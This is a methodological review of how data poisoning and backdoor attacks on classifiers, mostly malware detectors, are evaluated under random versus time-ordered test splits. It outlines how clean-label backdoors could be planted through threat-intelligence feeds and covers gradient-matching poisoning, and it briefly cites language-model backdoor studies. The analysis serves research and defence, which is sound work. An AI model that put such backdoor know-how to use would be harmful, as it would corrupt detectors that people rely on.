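# Random and time-ordered test splits in the evaluation of data poisoning attacks

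## Poisoning, drift and the choice of a test set

In a data poisoning attack, someone tampers with a machine learning system's training data so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. Researchers measure the attack by training a model on poisoned data and counting its errors on test data. The count also depends on how they choose the test data. If they choose it at random, the training and test data come from the same period. If they test only on data from after the training period, the count also includes errors caused by changes in the data since then, which would have happened without the attack but can look like its effects. Most of the direct evidence on this problem comes from malware detection, where files carry dates, change quickly and come in part from the attackers themselves.

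### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam or legitimate mail, or programs into malware or benign software. To build one, engineers collect examples, label each with its correct class, and describe each by a list of measurable properties, called features. A program's features might include its file size, the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs on the examples match the labels as closely as possible. Once deployed, the model classifies unlabeled inputs.

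Engineers want to know how often a model will be wrong on new inputs. They cannot measure this on the training examples, because the model may have memorised the answers. They therefore hold out a test set of labelled examples, which they keep out of training and use only to score the finished model. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a review of four decades of research on evaluating language processing systems, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) call the presence of test examples in the training data contamination. It may raise scores, and it makes memorisation hard to distinguish from real ability.

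A held-out test set is necessary, but it only estimates performance on inputs that resemble it. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) write in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research, that machine learning relies on the assumption that training data represent well enough the data the model will later receive. Poisoning breaks this assumption by corrupting the training data. The assumption can also fail because the inputs change over time.

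### What a poisoner may want

An attacker's crudest aim is to make the model do so badly on everything that its owners can no longer use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an early attack of this kind on spam filters. The attackers wrote spam full of words from legitimate mail, and a filter that learned from it began to block real mail. Such damage tends to show up in ordinary accuracy figures.

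In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify particular inputs, perhaps a single file, and doesn't mind if it works normally on the rest. This takes less control over the training set than degrading the model generally, as *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out, because the model as a whole has to change less.

A backdoor attack teaches a model to give a chosen output whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a vision system that fails to identify anyone whose shirt bears a certain symbol. The attacker must plant the trigger in the training images and later put it on the shirt. A successfully backdoored model behaves much like a clean one on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary test set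 gives little sign of the backdoor.

An attacker who controls the labels can easily plant a backdoor by putting the trigger on some malware and marking it benign. Often the attacker cannot change labels and has to use a clean-label attack, in which each poisoned sample keeps its correct label. NIST considers this lack of control over labels more realistic for backdoors, and notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples to work.

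"Clean-label" also has a second sense, which does not always match this one. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* quotes a definition that requires the poisoned data to "appear to be labeled correctly according to an expert observer". Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some image attacks published as clean-label do not meet this definition, including one that distorts a picture of a cat beyond recognition. For malware, the criterion that matters is control over the label, because antivirus software does most of the labelling.

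### A malware example from start to finish

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how a clean-label backdoor could get into a commercial malware detector. The attacker takes a harmless Windows program and sets a handful of its features to particular values, which together form the trigger. The program must still run. Changing working software is harder than editing a row of numbers because many features depend on one another or are hard to change directly. Severi and colleagues wrote a tool that could set 17 features on arbitrary Windows programs.

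The attacker then submits the altered program to a threat intelligence platform, a crowd-sourced feed from which security companies gather samples. The platform scans the program with a pool of antivirus engines, which correctly label it benign. A security company acquires the file and its label, along with many others, and trains its next detector on them. If the training set contains enough of the attacker's files, they form a dense cluster of benign examples around one unusual combination of feature values. The training algorithm shifts the boundary between malware and benign software to accommodate the cluster.

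Later, the attacker gives a real piece of malware the same feature values and releases it. The detector has learned to associate that combination with benign software, so it lets the file through. The attacker does not directly modify the model or change any labels.

The simplest measure of such an attack is the raw success rate: the share of attacked test inputs on which the poisoned model gives the attacker's desired output. If a researcher adds the trigger to 100 malware files and the poisoned detector passes 80 of them as benign, the raw success rate is 80 per cent, however many of those 80 an unpoisoned detector would also have missed. Severi and colleagues used a stricter measure, scoring the attack only on malware that the unpoisoned detector had recognised. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the success of attacks on image classifiers depended heavily on details of the test setup,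 such as the network architecture and the training routine. For malware, the dates of the files are another such detail.

### Random and time-ordered splits

A random split divides data into training and test sets by chance, ignoring dates. A time-ordered split uses only data from before a cutoff date for training and only data from after it for testing. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), a study of experimental bias in malware classification, requires every training file to be older than every test file.

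The table below shows a random split and a time-ordered split of twelve invented program files. The malware belongs to two families, which are groups of closely related malicious programs. Both splits use eight files for training and four for the test, and the time-ordered cutoff is the end of July.

| File | Month | Type | Random split | Time-ordered split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January | benign | train | train |
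| 2 | January | malware, family A | train | train |
| 3 | February | benign | train | train |
| 4 | March | malware, family A | test | train |
| 5 | April | benign | test | train |
| 6 | May | malware, family A | train | train |
| 7 | June | benign | train | train |
| 8 | July | malware, family A | train | train |
| 9 | August | benign | test | test |
| 10 | September | malware, family B | train | test |
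| 11 | October | benign | train | test |
| 12 | November | malware, family B | test | test |

Under the random split, the detector trains on file 10 and is then tested on file 12, which belongs to the same family. It also trains on a file from October before being tested on an earlier one from March, which no detector in use could do. Under the time-ordered split, the detector has seen no files from family B before the test. Cross-validation, a common procedure that repeats the random split until every file has been in the test set, does not remove this difference, because in most rounds each sizeable family will still have a member in the training set.

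*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide for security researchers, argues that random and time-ordered splits measure different things, and that only the time-ordered split measures what matters for deployment. Dhar and colleagues conclude from their review that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. These positions are closer than they look, because the guide requires a time-ordered split only for studies that make claims about future performance. A researcher who only wants to know whether a detector can learn a given trigger at all makes no such claim and may have good reason to use a random split, as long as nobody then cites the result as a forecast.

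Researchers cannot always choose a time-ordered split, because it needs dated files that span a useful period. Most security benchmarks lack a usable time axis, according to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*. A snapshot from a single moment contains no change over time, however researchers split it.

### Drift and its forms

Drift is any change over time in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them that is not caused by the attack under study. Papers define "concept drift" differently. Kan and colleagues use it for any divergence between a model's training data and the data it later receives, while *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences* (2025) uses it only for a change in the relation between input and label. The broad sense is safer for interpreting attack results, since any of these changes can add errors.

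The inputs may change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) gives the example of a software update that replaces some of the system functions that programs call. Both benign and malicious programs start calling the new functions, so a detector that relied on the old ones has less information for telling them apart.

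The class proportions may change, so that malware becomes more or less common while each class looks the same as before. Suppose malware makes up 6 per cent of the apps in a store one year and 16 per cent the next. A detector that misses the same fraction of malware in both years will let through far more of it in the second. Both figures are within the range of published estimates for Android that Kan and colleagues collected, from about 6 per cent in industry data to 16.3 per cent in a 2023 analysis of a large app archive. These estimates cover different collections of apps, so they do not by themselves show a rise, though they do show how uncertain the true proportion is.

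The relation between input and label may also change, so that the same features call for a different label. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) describes a new malware family that is indistinguishable from benign software in the features the detector uses. Features that used to indicate benign software now often indicate malware, but the model still labels them benign. New families are easy to find in collections with dated samples. *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences* ordered its samples by time and found that two families, Adload and Lokibot, appeared only late in the sequence. It kept both out of the training set and used them to test the detector on unfamiliar malware.

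Papers disagree about whether a new malware family changes only the inputs or also the relation between inputs and labels. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* treats new families as a change in the inputs, and holds that drift in malware affects nothing else. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of detectors that adapt to drift, names the evolving behaviour of malware as the main cause of change in the relation. The answer probably depends on the features. If the new family falls in a region where the detector has seen no files, only the inputs have changed. If it falls among benign programs, the correct label for that region has changed too. The same family could therefore count as different forms of drift for detectors that use different features.

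Drift also varies in speed. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) contrast the tastes of a recommendation system's users, which may change over time, with a sensor that suddenly breaks and forces a whole network to adapt. So a test set from just after the cutoff may contain almost no drift or a great deal.

Adversaries can cause drift without poisoning the training data. According to *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and revise the code until no scanner flags it. Detectors then miss the finished malware.

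### Three explanations for one error

Suppose an attacker has poisoned the training files in the time-ordered column of the table. A researcher adds the trigger to file 12, and the detector classifies it as benign. This error could have any of three causes. The backdoor may have worked. The detector may have been weak from the start, and might have missed a family A file from July just as readily. Or the detector may have been good in July and failed because family B appeared in September, in which case a detector trained on clean data would also have missed file 12. The error adds the same amount to the raw success rate in all three cases. The causes can also combine, for instance when drift has brought a file close to the boundary and the poison pushes it over.

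Malware detectors face all three at once because of how their owners update them. According to *Trident*, experts usually respond to drift by labelling a selection of new samples at intervals, adding them to the training set and retraining. The new samples come from outside the company, and Severi and colleagues estimate that a satisfactory detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, far too many to inspect carefully. An attacker can therefore poison the detector through the same updates that are meant to correct drift. Even without poisoning, the detector is likely to be weakest on the newest malware, because it has the fewest examples of it.

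Other systems that learn from outsiders are in the same position. NIST cautions that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process, but it lists several documented cases. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam filter. Someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal would misclassify the family. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, was shut down in less than a day. In each case the attackers created the poisoned data after the system was released and relied on it continuing to learn.

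Industrial plants are perhaps the clearest example of poisoning that looks like drift. A plant's normal readings change as it operates, so engineers often retrain the detectors that guard its control systems to keep up. NIST explains that an attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so that a real attack later goes unnoticed. The detector adapts to the poison as it would to any other change in the readings.

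## Breaking an attack success rate into its causes

To find out why the poisoned detector classified the triggered file 12 as benign, a researcher needs a clean counterpart, a second detector trained the same way on the same data without the poison. Both detectors classify two versions of the file, one plain and one with the trigger. If the clean counterpart misses the plain file, the attacker needed neither the poison nor the trigger. If it catches the plain file but misses the triggered one, the trigger was enough by itself. If it catches both, the poison is the likely cause.

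### Four miss rates and one equation

Repeating this comparison for every malware file in a test set gives four miss rates for one test period.

| Detector | Miss rate on plain malware | Miss rate on triggered malware |
|---|---|---|
| Clean counterpart | C₀ | C₁ |
| Poisoned model | P₀ | P₁ |

P₁ is the raw success rate. C₀ is the rate of baseline misses, the malware that would have got through without any attack. The difference C₁ − C₀ is the trigger-only effect: the misses that the trigger adds when nobody has poisoned the detector. The difference P₁ − C₁ is the poison effect. Together they make up the raw success rate:

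raw success rate = baseline misses + trigger-only effect + poison effect

P₁ = C₀ + (C₁ − C₀) + (P₁ − C₁)

The breakdown is arithmetic and holds for any four numbers, but treating its parts as causes assumes that the poison is the only difference between the two detectors. Two training runs on identical data can produce slightly different detectors, and adding harmless files instead of the poison might also change a detector, so a small poison effect from a single pair of runs is weak evidence that the poison caused the change.

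A researcher could also add the poison first (P₀ − C₀) and the trigger second (P₁ − P₀) and reach the same total. In a working backdoor, most of the misses appear only when poison and trigger are combined, so the order determines which of the two is credited with them. Crediting the poison seems reasonable, because without it the detector would not have learned to associate the trigger with benign software.

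P₀ drops out of the equation, but it shows whether the poison also makes the detector miss more ordinary malware. If the poison adds 1 percentage point of misses on ordinary malware and 70 points on malware with the trigger, then 69 of the 70 points depend on the trigger.

The usual measures describe the poisoned model, so they fill only the bottom row of the table. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) reports the raw success rate and clean accuracy, which is the poisoned model's performance on a test set without the trigger. These two figures can show that a backdoor works and is well hidden, but not how often the attacker would have succeeded without the poisoning.

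Filling the top row takes one clean training run and some extra testing. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) already trains a clean baseline for every combination of dataset and model, and prepares one test set with the trigger and one without. It stamps the trigger, a small white square in the corner, only on test images from outside the attacker's target class. Otherwise, an image already in that class would count as a successful attack whenever the model classified it correctly. Running the clean baselines on both test sets would fill the whole table.

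The poison effect has a direct precedent in research on language models. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) trains one model on clean data and one on poisoned data, runs both on the same triggered test set, and takes the difference between their success rates. It concludes that the backdoor did not cause most of the misclassifications in its tests of stealthy text attacks, and that earlier work had greatly overestimated those attacks. Its measure uses the absolute value of the difference, so the result would look like attack power even if the poisoned model made fewer errors than the clean one. Keeping the sign of the difference avoids this problem.

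### What a trigger can do by itself

A plain white square should have little effect on a classifier that has never learned to respond to it. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) instead uses a neural network to generate the trigger, and reports that any network able to link inputs with labels can do this. A trigger made from what a network has learned about a class might well push even a clean classifier towards that class.

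Malware triggers may have the same problem. Some attacks build the trigger from feature values that are common in benign software, which could make a malicious file look more benign to any detector, poisoned or clean. The attacker could then disguise malware without access to the training data, and a raw success rate would overstate the effect of the poisoning.

A trigger can also make harmless software look malicious to a model trained on clean data. Severi and colleagues found that a clean neural network often classified almost all benign programs carrying the trigger as malicious. This happened when the attacker chose influential features and picked a value for each separately, which can produce combinations that no real program has. When the attacker chose combinations that already occurred together in benign programs, the clean network's accuracy on benign files changed by about 0.3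 per cent on average.

These results concern benign files, so we can only infer what the same triggers do to malware. If a trigger also makes malware look more malicious, the clean counterpart will miss fewer triggered files than plain ones, and the trigger-only effect will be negative. The poison then has to offset this negative effect, so subtracting only the baseline misses from the raw success rate would understate the poison's effect.

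### Attacks without a trigger

Some targeted attacks do not change the test input. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular bag as safe. The attacker cannot alter the scanner's picture of the bag, but can make tiny changes to a small fraction of the scanner's training images.

Their method, gradient matching, uses the gradients that a neural network repeatedly computes during training. A gradient shows how to adjust the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors on the current examples. The attacker takes a clean trained network and computes the gradient that would move it towards misclassifying the target. The attacker then adjusts the poisoned images, within a limit that keeps the changes hard to see, until their average gradient points in nearly the same direction. When the victim later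 trains a new network on these images, ordinary training steps also move it towards misclassifying the target. Geiping and colleagues showed that this could work on ImageNet, a large image collection, with changes to only 0.1 per cent of the training images.

With no trigger, the trigger-only effect disappears and the equation gets shorter:

raw success rate = baseline misses + poison effect

P₀ = C₀ + (P₀ − C₀)

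The rates here cover only the attacker's chosen targets and count only the errors the attacker wants. If the attacker wants an otter classified as a dog, a clean model that classifies it as a cat has made an error, but the error doesn't count as a baseline success. Malware detectors usually have only two classes, so every baseline miss is an error the attacker wants. Baseline misses therefore matter more in malware detection than in most image experiments.

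### A worked example with two test periods

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains a poisoned detector and its clean counterpart on files from before a cutoff date. The first test uses held-out malware from the same period, and the second uses malware from several months later.

In the first test, the clean counterpart misses 7 per cent of plain malware and 10 per cent of triggered malware, while the poisoned model misses 80 per cent of triggered malware. In the later test, the same three rates are 30, 38 and 85 per cent. The equation divides the poisoned model's miss rates as follows, in percentage points.

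| Part | Same period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline misses | 7 | 30 | +23 |
| Trigger-only effect | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| Poison effect | 70 | 47 | −23 |
| Raw success rate | 80 | 85 | +5 |

The change in poison effect between the two periods is the later poison effect minus the earlier one:

change in poison effect = (P₁ − C₁ in the later period) − (P₁ − C₁ in the earlier period) = 47 − 70 = −23 points

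Statisticians call this a difference in differences. That baseline misses rise by the same 23 points is a coincidence of the chosen numbers.

The filtered success rate counts only malware that the clean counterpart catches in its plain form. If every baseline miss remains a miss after the attack, the filtered rate is (P₁ − C₀) / (1 − C₀). That is (80 − 7) / 93, or 78.5 per cent, in the first period and (85 − 30) / 70, or 78.6 per cent, in the later one. So on the same results, the raw success rate rises between the two periods, the poison effect falls by a third and the filtered success rate barely changes.

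All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. An attacker who wants to know how likely a triggered file is to get through should use the raw success rate, which has risen. Someone deciding whether to remove the poison and retrain on the same old data should use the poison effect. Retraining this way would have prevented 70 misses per 100 triggered files in the first period, but now it would prevent only 47, and the clean detector would still miss 38. A researcher asking whether the backdoor still works on malware that the detector would otherwise have caught should use the filtered rate, which has changed little.

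The poison effect fell almost entirely because drift left fewer files for the poison to affect, so the fall does not show that the backdoor has faded. The poison can add misses only among triggered files that the clean counterpart catches. The clean counterpart caught 90 of every 100 triggered files in the first period and 62 in the later one. If the poison reversed none of the clean counterpart's misses, it got 70 of the 90 through (78 per cent) and 47 of the 62 (76 per cent).

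A poison effect of 47 points is a net figure. The poisoned model may miss exactly 47 files that the clean model catches, or it may miss more and catch some that the clean model misses. With these numbers, it could newly miss as many as 62 files and newly catch 15. In the first period the range is narrower, between 70 and 80 newly missed files. Only file-by-file results can show the actual number, and they matter more as drift makes the clean model worse.

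### Counting only what a clean model catches

Severi and colleagues' stricter measure, the filtered success rate, leaves out malware that a clean model already classifies as benign. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which describes a backdoor that protects only the attacker's own malware, uses the same measure because leaving out malware that doesn't need a backdoor makes the backdoor's own impact easier to measure.

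The reasoning is sound for baseline misses, because the filter hardly changes the result when they are rare. The clean detectors that Severi and colleagues tested missed 1.7 and 1.1 per cent of Windows malware, 0.2 per cent of malicious PDF files and 7.6 per cent of malicious Android apps, so even for Android the filter left more than nine files in ten.

But the filter checks each file without the trigger, whereas the attack uses the file with it. A file can pass the check and then get past the clean detector once the trigger is added, and the filtered rate still counts it as a success. In the invented example, this happens with 3 of the 93 remaining files in the first period and 8 of the 70 in the second, or about 3 and 11 per cent, again assuming that baseline misses stay misses. Subtracting these from the filtered rates leaves 75 per cent in the first period and 67 per cent in the second.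 So the filtered rate looked steady partly because the trigger had become better at getting files past a clean detector.

Testing the clean counterpart on the triggered files removes this problem. A researcher can then either keep only the files that the clean counterpart catches with the trigger in place, which gives the 78 and 76 per cent calculated above, or skip the filter and report the poison effect.

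Drift also changes which files pass the filter, and testing on triggered files does not correct for this. The filter keeps 93 of every 100 files in the first period and 70 in the second, and the 30 it drops in the second are unlikely to be a random sample. They will tend to be the files least like the training data, such as members of new families, while the 70 that remain are those the old detector still detects. If family B has replaced much of family A by the later period, the filtered rate may mostly describe the attack on what is left of family A. Even if the filtered rate stays constant over time, it is therefore measured on different kinds of malware in the two periods, and the later group is easier to detect than that period's malware as a whole.

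Reporting the share of files that the filter drops in each period would at least warn readers of this. It would also help them compare detectors. The filter keeps different files for a weak detector than for a strong one, so an attack's filtered rates against the two have different denominators even in the same month.

The short formula for the filtered rate is also less reliable under drift. It assumes that every baseline miss remains a miss, but a poisoned model may catch some files that the clean model missed. If it catches a tenth of them, the filtered rate in the example rises from 78.5 to 79.2 per cent in the first period and from 78.6 to 82.9 per cent in the later one. The later change is larger because baseline misses make up 30 per cent of the malware in that period. When file-by-file results are available, they are a better basis for the filtered rate than published averages.

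### Targets that were weak before the attack

A filter sorts inputs into those a clean model gets right and those it gets wrong, but the inputs it gets right can still differ greatly in how easy they are to attack. Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured these differences for targeted attacks without triggers in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025, revised September 2026).

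One study used gradient matching against photographs of planes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. It tried to get each of 100 planes misclassified as each of the nine other classes, making 900 attacks, and repeated each attack on eight newly trained networks. The poison made up 1 per cent of the training data. On average the attacks succeeded 78.94 per cent of the time, but few individual attacks had a success rate near that average. 58.67 per cent of the attacks worked on all eight networks, and 17.44 per cent worked less than 40 per cent of the time. The average over random targets therefore depends on how many easy targets the sample contains.

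To predict which targets would be easy to attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and recorded how each one classified every test image after each of 40 passes through the training data. An image's ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of its 4,000 classifications that are correct. Clean networks learn an image with a high EPA early and keep getting it right. A low EPA means that they often get the image wrong or keep changing their answer, which suggests that it lies close to a boundary between classes and that a small shift would be enough to get it misclassified.

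The planes with the highest EPA were much harder to attack. Gradient matching succeeded on them 47.28 per cent of the time, against 93.83 per cent for the planes with the lowest EPA. The same pattern held for three photographs of cars. The attack worked in 22 per cent of trials on a car with an EPA of 0.9988, 90 per cent on one with an EPA of 0.6775, and 99 per cent on one with an EPA of 0.0275, which clean networks almost never recognised.

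Clean networks often misclassify the low-EPA images without any attack. These baseline misses could explain some of the 47-point gap between the two groups of planes, but not most of it. Each attack aims at one particular wrong class, and a clean network puts each image into only one class. Averaged over all nine wrong classes, baseline misses can therefore contribute at most one ninth, or about 11 percentage points, to the success rate.

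Xu and colleagues dealt with baseline misses in two other tests. In a study of how the attacker's choice of class mattered, they first removed 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of target and class because the clean model already gave the attacker's answer. (The count must draw on several clean models, since one model could rule out at most 1,000 pairs, one for each target.) They also ran two other attacks on a network that had learned from a related dataset and needed only a new final layer, using only images that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. These attacks alter training images so that the network's internal representation of them lies close to the target's or surrounds it.

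| Attack | Success on high-EPA targets | Success on low-EPA targets |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

All of these targets would have passed the filter that the malware studies used. Some were easy to attack because of a weakness that existed before the attack. A clean model's final answers did not reveal this weakness, and its final confidence revealed little. In one comparison, Xu and colleagues picked lower-EPA planes that the fully trained clean network classified with 99.99 per cent confidence on average. Attacks on them succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 46.8 per cent for high-EPA planes, which the network classified with slightly lower confidence.

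Adding more poison did not make up for the difficulty of a hard target. In a small test on ten hard and ten easy target images, raising the poison from 1 to 5 per cent of the training data increased success on the hard targets only from 63.8 to 72.5 per cent. Success on the easy targets reached 70 per cent with only 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned.

These comparisons use targets from the two extremes of EPA, which makes EPA look like a better predictor than it is for ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between EPA and attack success was only −0.144 for gradient matching and −0.511 for bullseye polytope. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the relation broke down. In one test it reversed, and success rates were 65.6 per cent on high-EPA targets and 25 per cent on low-EPA ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images per class,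 500, which left the networks underfitted and their training histories noisy. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The wide variation between targets is better established than any way of predicting it.

They recommend that evaluators report success on the hardest targets, because security guarantees concern the worst case. This is a sensible way to find out how strong an attack is, but a defender's worst case may be different, since an attacker who only needs to get something past the detector can choose an easy target. A malware author with twenty variants of a program can release whichever one works. Results for both the hardest and the easiest targets are therefore more useful than either alone.

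### Results that depend on the test setup

Attack success depends on more than the properties of the target. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), an early study of image backdoors, found that success also varied widely with the network architecture, the trigger pattern and the techniques used to prevent overfitting. Schwarzschild and colleagues later ran four published attacks through a common set of tests, changing one part of the setup at a time.

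Success rates fell when the training method or model architecture changed, even though the attacks and the attackers' goals stayed the same. In a close copy of feature collision's original setup, that attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time and convex polytope, a related attack, 88 per cent. With a more common training algorithm and routine changes to the training images, such as random crops and mirror images, feature collision's rate fell to 51 per cent and convex polytope's to 19 per cent. A backdoor attack that had worked 69 per cent of the time on an older architecture worked 18 per cent of the time on a more modern one.

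Dataset size also affected success rates. Researchers usually describe the strength of a poisoning attack by the percentage of training data that the attacker controls. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that a fixed percentage does not make results from datasets of different sizes comparable. When they held it at 1 per cent and changed the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent trend, and two attacks swapped ranks. The same caution should apply to comparisons between random and time-ordered splits. If the time-ordered split leaves fewer files for training, that alone may make the attack stronger or weaker, even without drift.

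Their remedy was a benchmark with fixed datasets, a common limit on how much the attacker can alter an image, and randomly chosen targets. Most of its tests average the results of 100 independent trials. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded 26 per cent of the time and the other five attacks less than 3 per cent. The rates below 3 per cent may not reflect any effect of the poison, because a classifier that gets 90 per cent of images right will mistakenly put about 1 per cent of them into any given wrong class even without an attack.

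The benchmark's 26 per cent is also far below the 79 per cent that Xu and colleagues later found for gradient matching, although both tests used CIFAR-10 and poisoned 1 per cent of the data. The benchmark averaged over three architectures, trained for five times as long and drew its targets from all classes, whereas the later test used one architecture and drew its targets only from planes. Each figure could be correct for its setup, but neither would be a fair baseline for measuring how the attack changes over time.

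### Whether drift creates easier targets

If images that are harder for clean networks to classify are also easier to poison, and drift makes malware harder for a detector to classify, then newer malware may be easier to poison than older malware. Poison and drift would then strengthen each other. This is an inference, because Xu and colleagues did not study drift or malware. They also excluded backdoors, reasoning that the difficulty of a backdoor attack depends largely on the choice of trigger.

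Even if the finding does carry over, drift would not necessarily produce more easy targets. A new version of a known program might move closer to the boundary, where the detector only just catches it. That file would be an easy target, and some of the poison's added misses would be possible only because of the drift. But a file from a new family might land well inside the region of benign software, where a clean detector would consistently miss it and the poison could not add a miss. In the invented example, the rise in baseline misses from 7 to 30 per cent represents files of this second kind, which reduce the poison effect.

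Drift might also make an attack miss its target. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that feature collision worked only 7 per cent of the time when they replaced the target image with its mirror image. An attacker who poisons a detector to protect one program, and then revises the program before releasing it, might lose that protection in the same way. Backdoors should be less fragile because they are meant to work on any file with the trigger. But the trigger still has to outweigh the file's other features, and in a new family those may be unlike any the poison was designed to overcome.

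Easy targets are hard to identify among new malware because computing EPA requires the correct label, which a defender often lacks for a recent file. In place of the correct label, Xu and colleagues propose using the class that clean networks choose most often. Among the 20 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images where that choice was most consistent, it was correct 99.55 per cent of the time. This substitute could fail badly under drift. If clean detectors consistently mistake a new family for benign software, its files will look like the hardest targets, even though the detectors already misclassify them without an attack.

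A researcher with labelled files from both periods could test the idea by using clean detectors to compute each file's EPA, then comparing the poison effect on old and new malware with similar EPA. If newer files are easier to poison only because more of them are unstable, the effect should be about the same for both groups. If it differs, drift is changing the attack in some other way.

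## What a random split isolates and what it leaks

The simplest way to keep drift out of an attack's success rate is to draw the training and test files from the same months. Yang and colleagues did this when they tested Jigsaw Puzzle, their backdoor that protects only the attacker's own malware. They chose not to split their files by time, although the files were dated.

### The Jigsaw Puzzle experiments

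Yang and colleagues assembled 149,534 Android apps from January 2015 to October 2016, taken from AndroZoo, a large archive of dated apps. They counted an app as benign if no antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and left out apps flagged by one to three engines. The collection had 134,759 benign apps and 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families, though 13 of those families accounted for 80 per cent of the malware. They put a random 67 per cent of the apps in the training set and the rest in the test set, explaining that they wanted to evaluate backdoors "without the effect of goodware/malware evolution".

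Earlier backdoors in malware detectors worked for any malicious file with the trigger. But malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's programs, and a backdoor that works for everybody is easier to find. Jigsaw Puzzle therefore uses a trigger that works only when combined with traits that members of one malware family already share. The attacker adds this trigger to benign apps, which keep their correct label. In the main experiments, the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, or about 100 apps.

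Yang and colleagues picked ten malware families of different sizes and attacked on behalf of each in turn. For each trigger, they trained the detector, a small neural network, five times and averaged the results. The success rates below cover only malware that a clean detector recognises.

| Protected family | Apps | Success on that family | Success on other malware | F1 on clean samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
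| Plankton | 34 | 97.7% | 18.3% | 0.927 |
| Mobisec | 48 | 97.9% | 23.4% | 0.927 |
| Adwo | 60 | 81.0% | 28.2% | 0.928 |
| Youmi | 65 | 80.0% | 47.6% | 0.928 |
| Cussul | 117 | 91.6% | 66.3% | 0.927 |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95.4% | 50.0% | 0.927 |
| Anydown | 188 | 95.9% | 14.0% | 0.924 |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 92.7% | 8.7% | 0.925 |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74.2% | 12.3% | 0.923 |
| Kuguo | 2,845 | 96.8% | 41.2% | 0.912 |

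The F1 score in the last column combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. The clean detector scored 0.926 and the poisoned ones scored close to that, so the poison barely affected ordinary performance. The only visible drop, to 0.912 for Kuguo, is slightly below the "always above 0.92" stated in the paper's text.

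Airpush was the hardest family to protect. Its apps tend to carry many features typical of malware, and Yang and colleagues suspect that a small trigger cannot outweigh them. Different settings raised the success rate to 90.8 per cent, but the trigger then also protected 42.3 per cent of other malware.

These figures come from editing lists of features. When Yang and colleagues built the triggers from working code, the code introduced extra features. The success rate on the protected family then ranged from 69.3 to 100 per cent, but for four of the ten families the trigger also hid at least 87 per cent of other malware.

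In a supplement, Yang and colleagues repeated the feature-level attack on BODMAS, again with a random 67/33 split. BODMAS contains 134,435 Windows files from August 2019 to September 2020. Attack success rates on ten families ranged from 77.4 to 100 per cent, and F1 stayed between 0.980 and 0.982. The backdoor was less selective than on Android. Two of the researchers had helped to create BODMAS for studying how malware changes over time, so a lack of dates cannot explain the random split.

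### The case for leaving time out

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), whose four authors all later worked on Jigsaw Puzzle, argues more fully for the same choice. It describes an evasion attack, which alters malware to fool a trained detector and involves no poisoning. The paper accepts that random splits can inflate detection results, but argues that with a time-ordered split, nobody could tell whether the attack succeeded because the classifier was weak or because malware had naturally evolved.

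The argument also applies to poisoning. Under a random split, if a poisoned detector misses triggered malware that its clean counterpart catches, drift cannot be the reason. The comparison shows whether the poison works at all, which may be enough for a researcher who is still developing an attack or comparing two defences.

A random split also keeps small families in the experiment, because it almost always puts some of a family's apps in the training set and some in the test set. With a time-ordered split, a family the size of Plankton, which has 34 apps, might have died out before any cutoff date a researcher would choose, leaving none of its apps in the test set.

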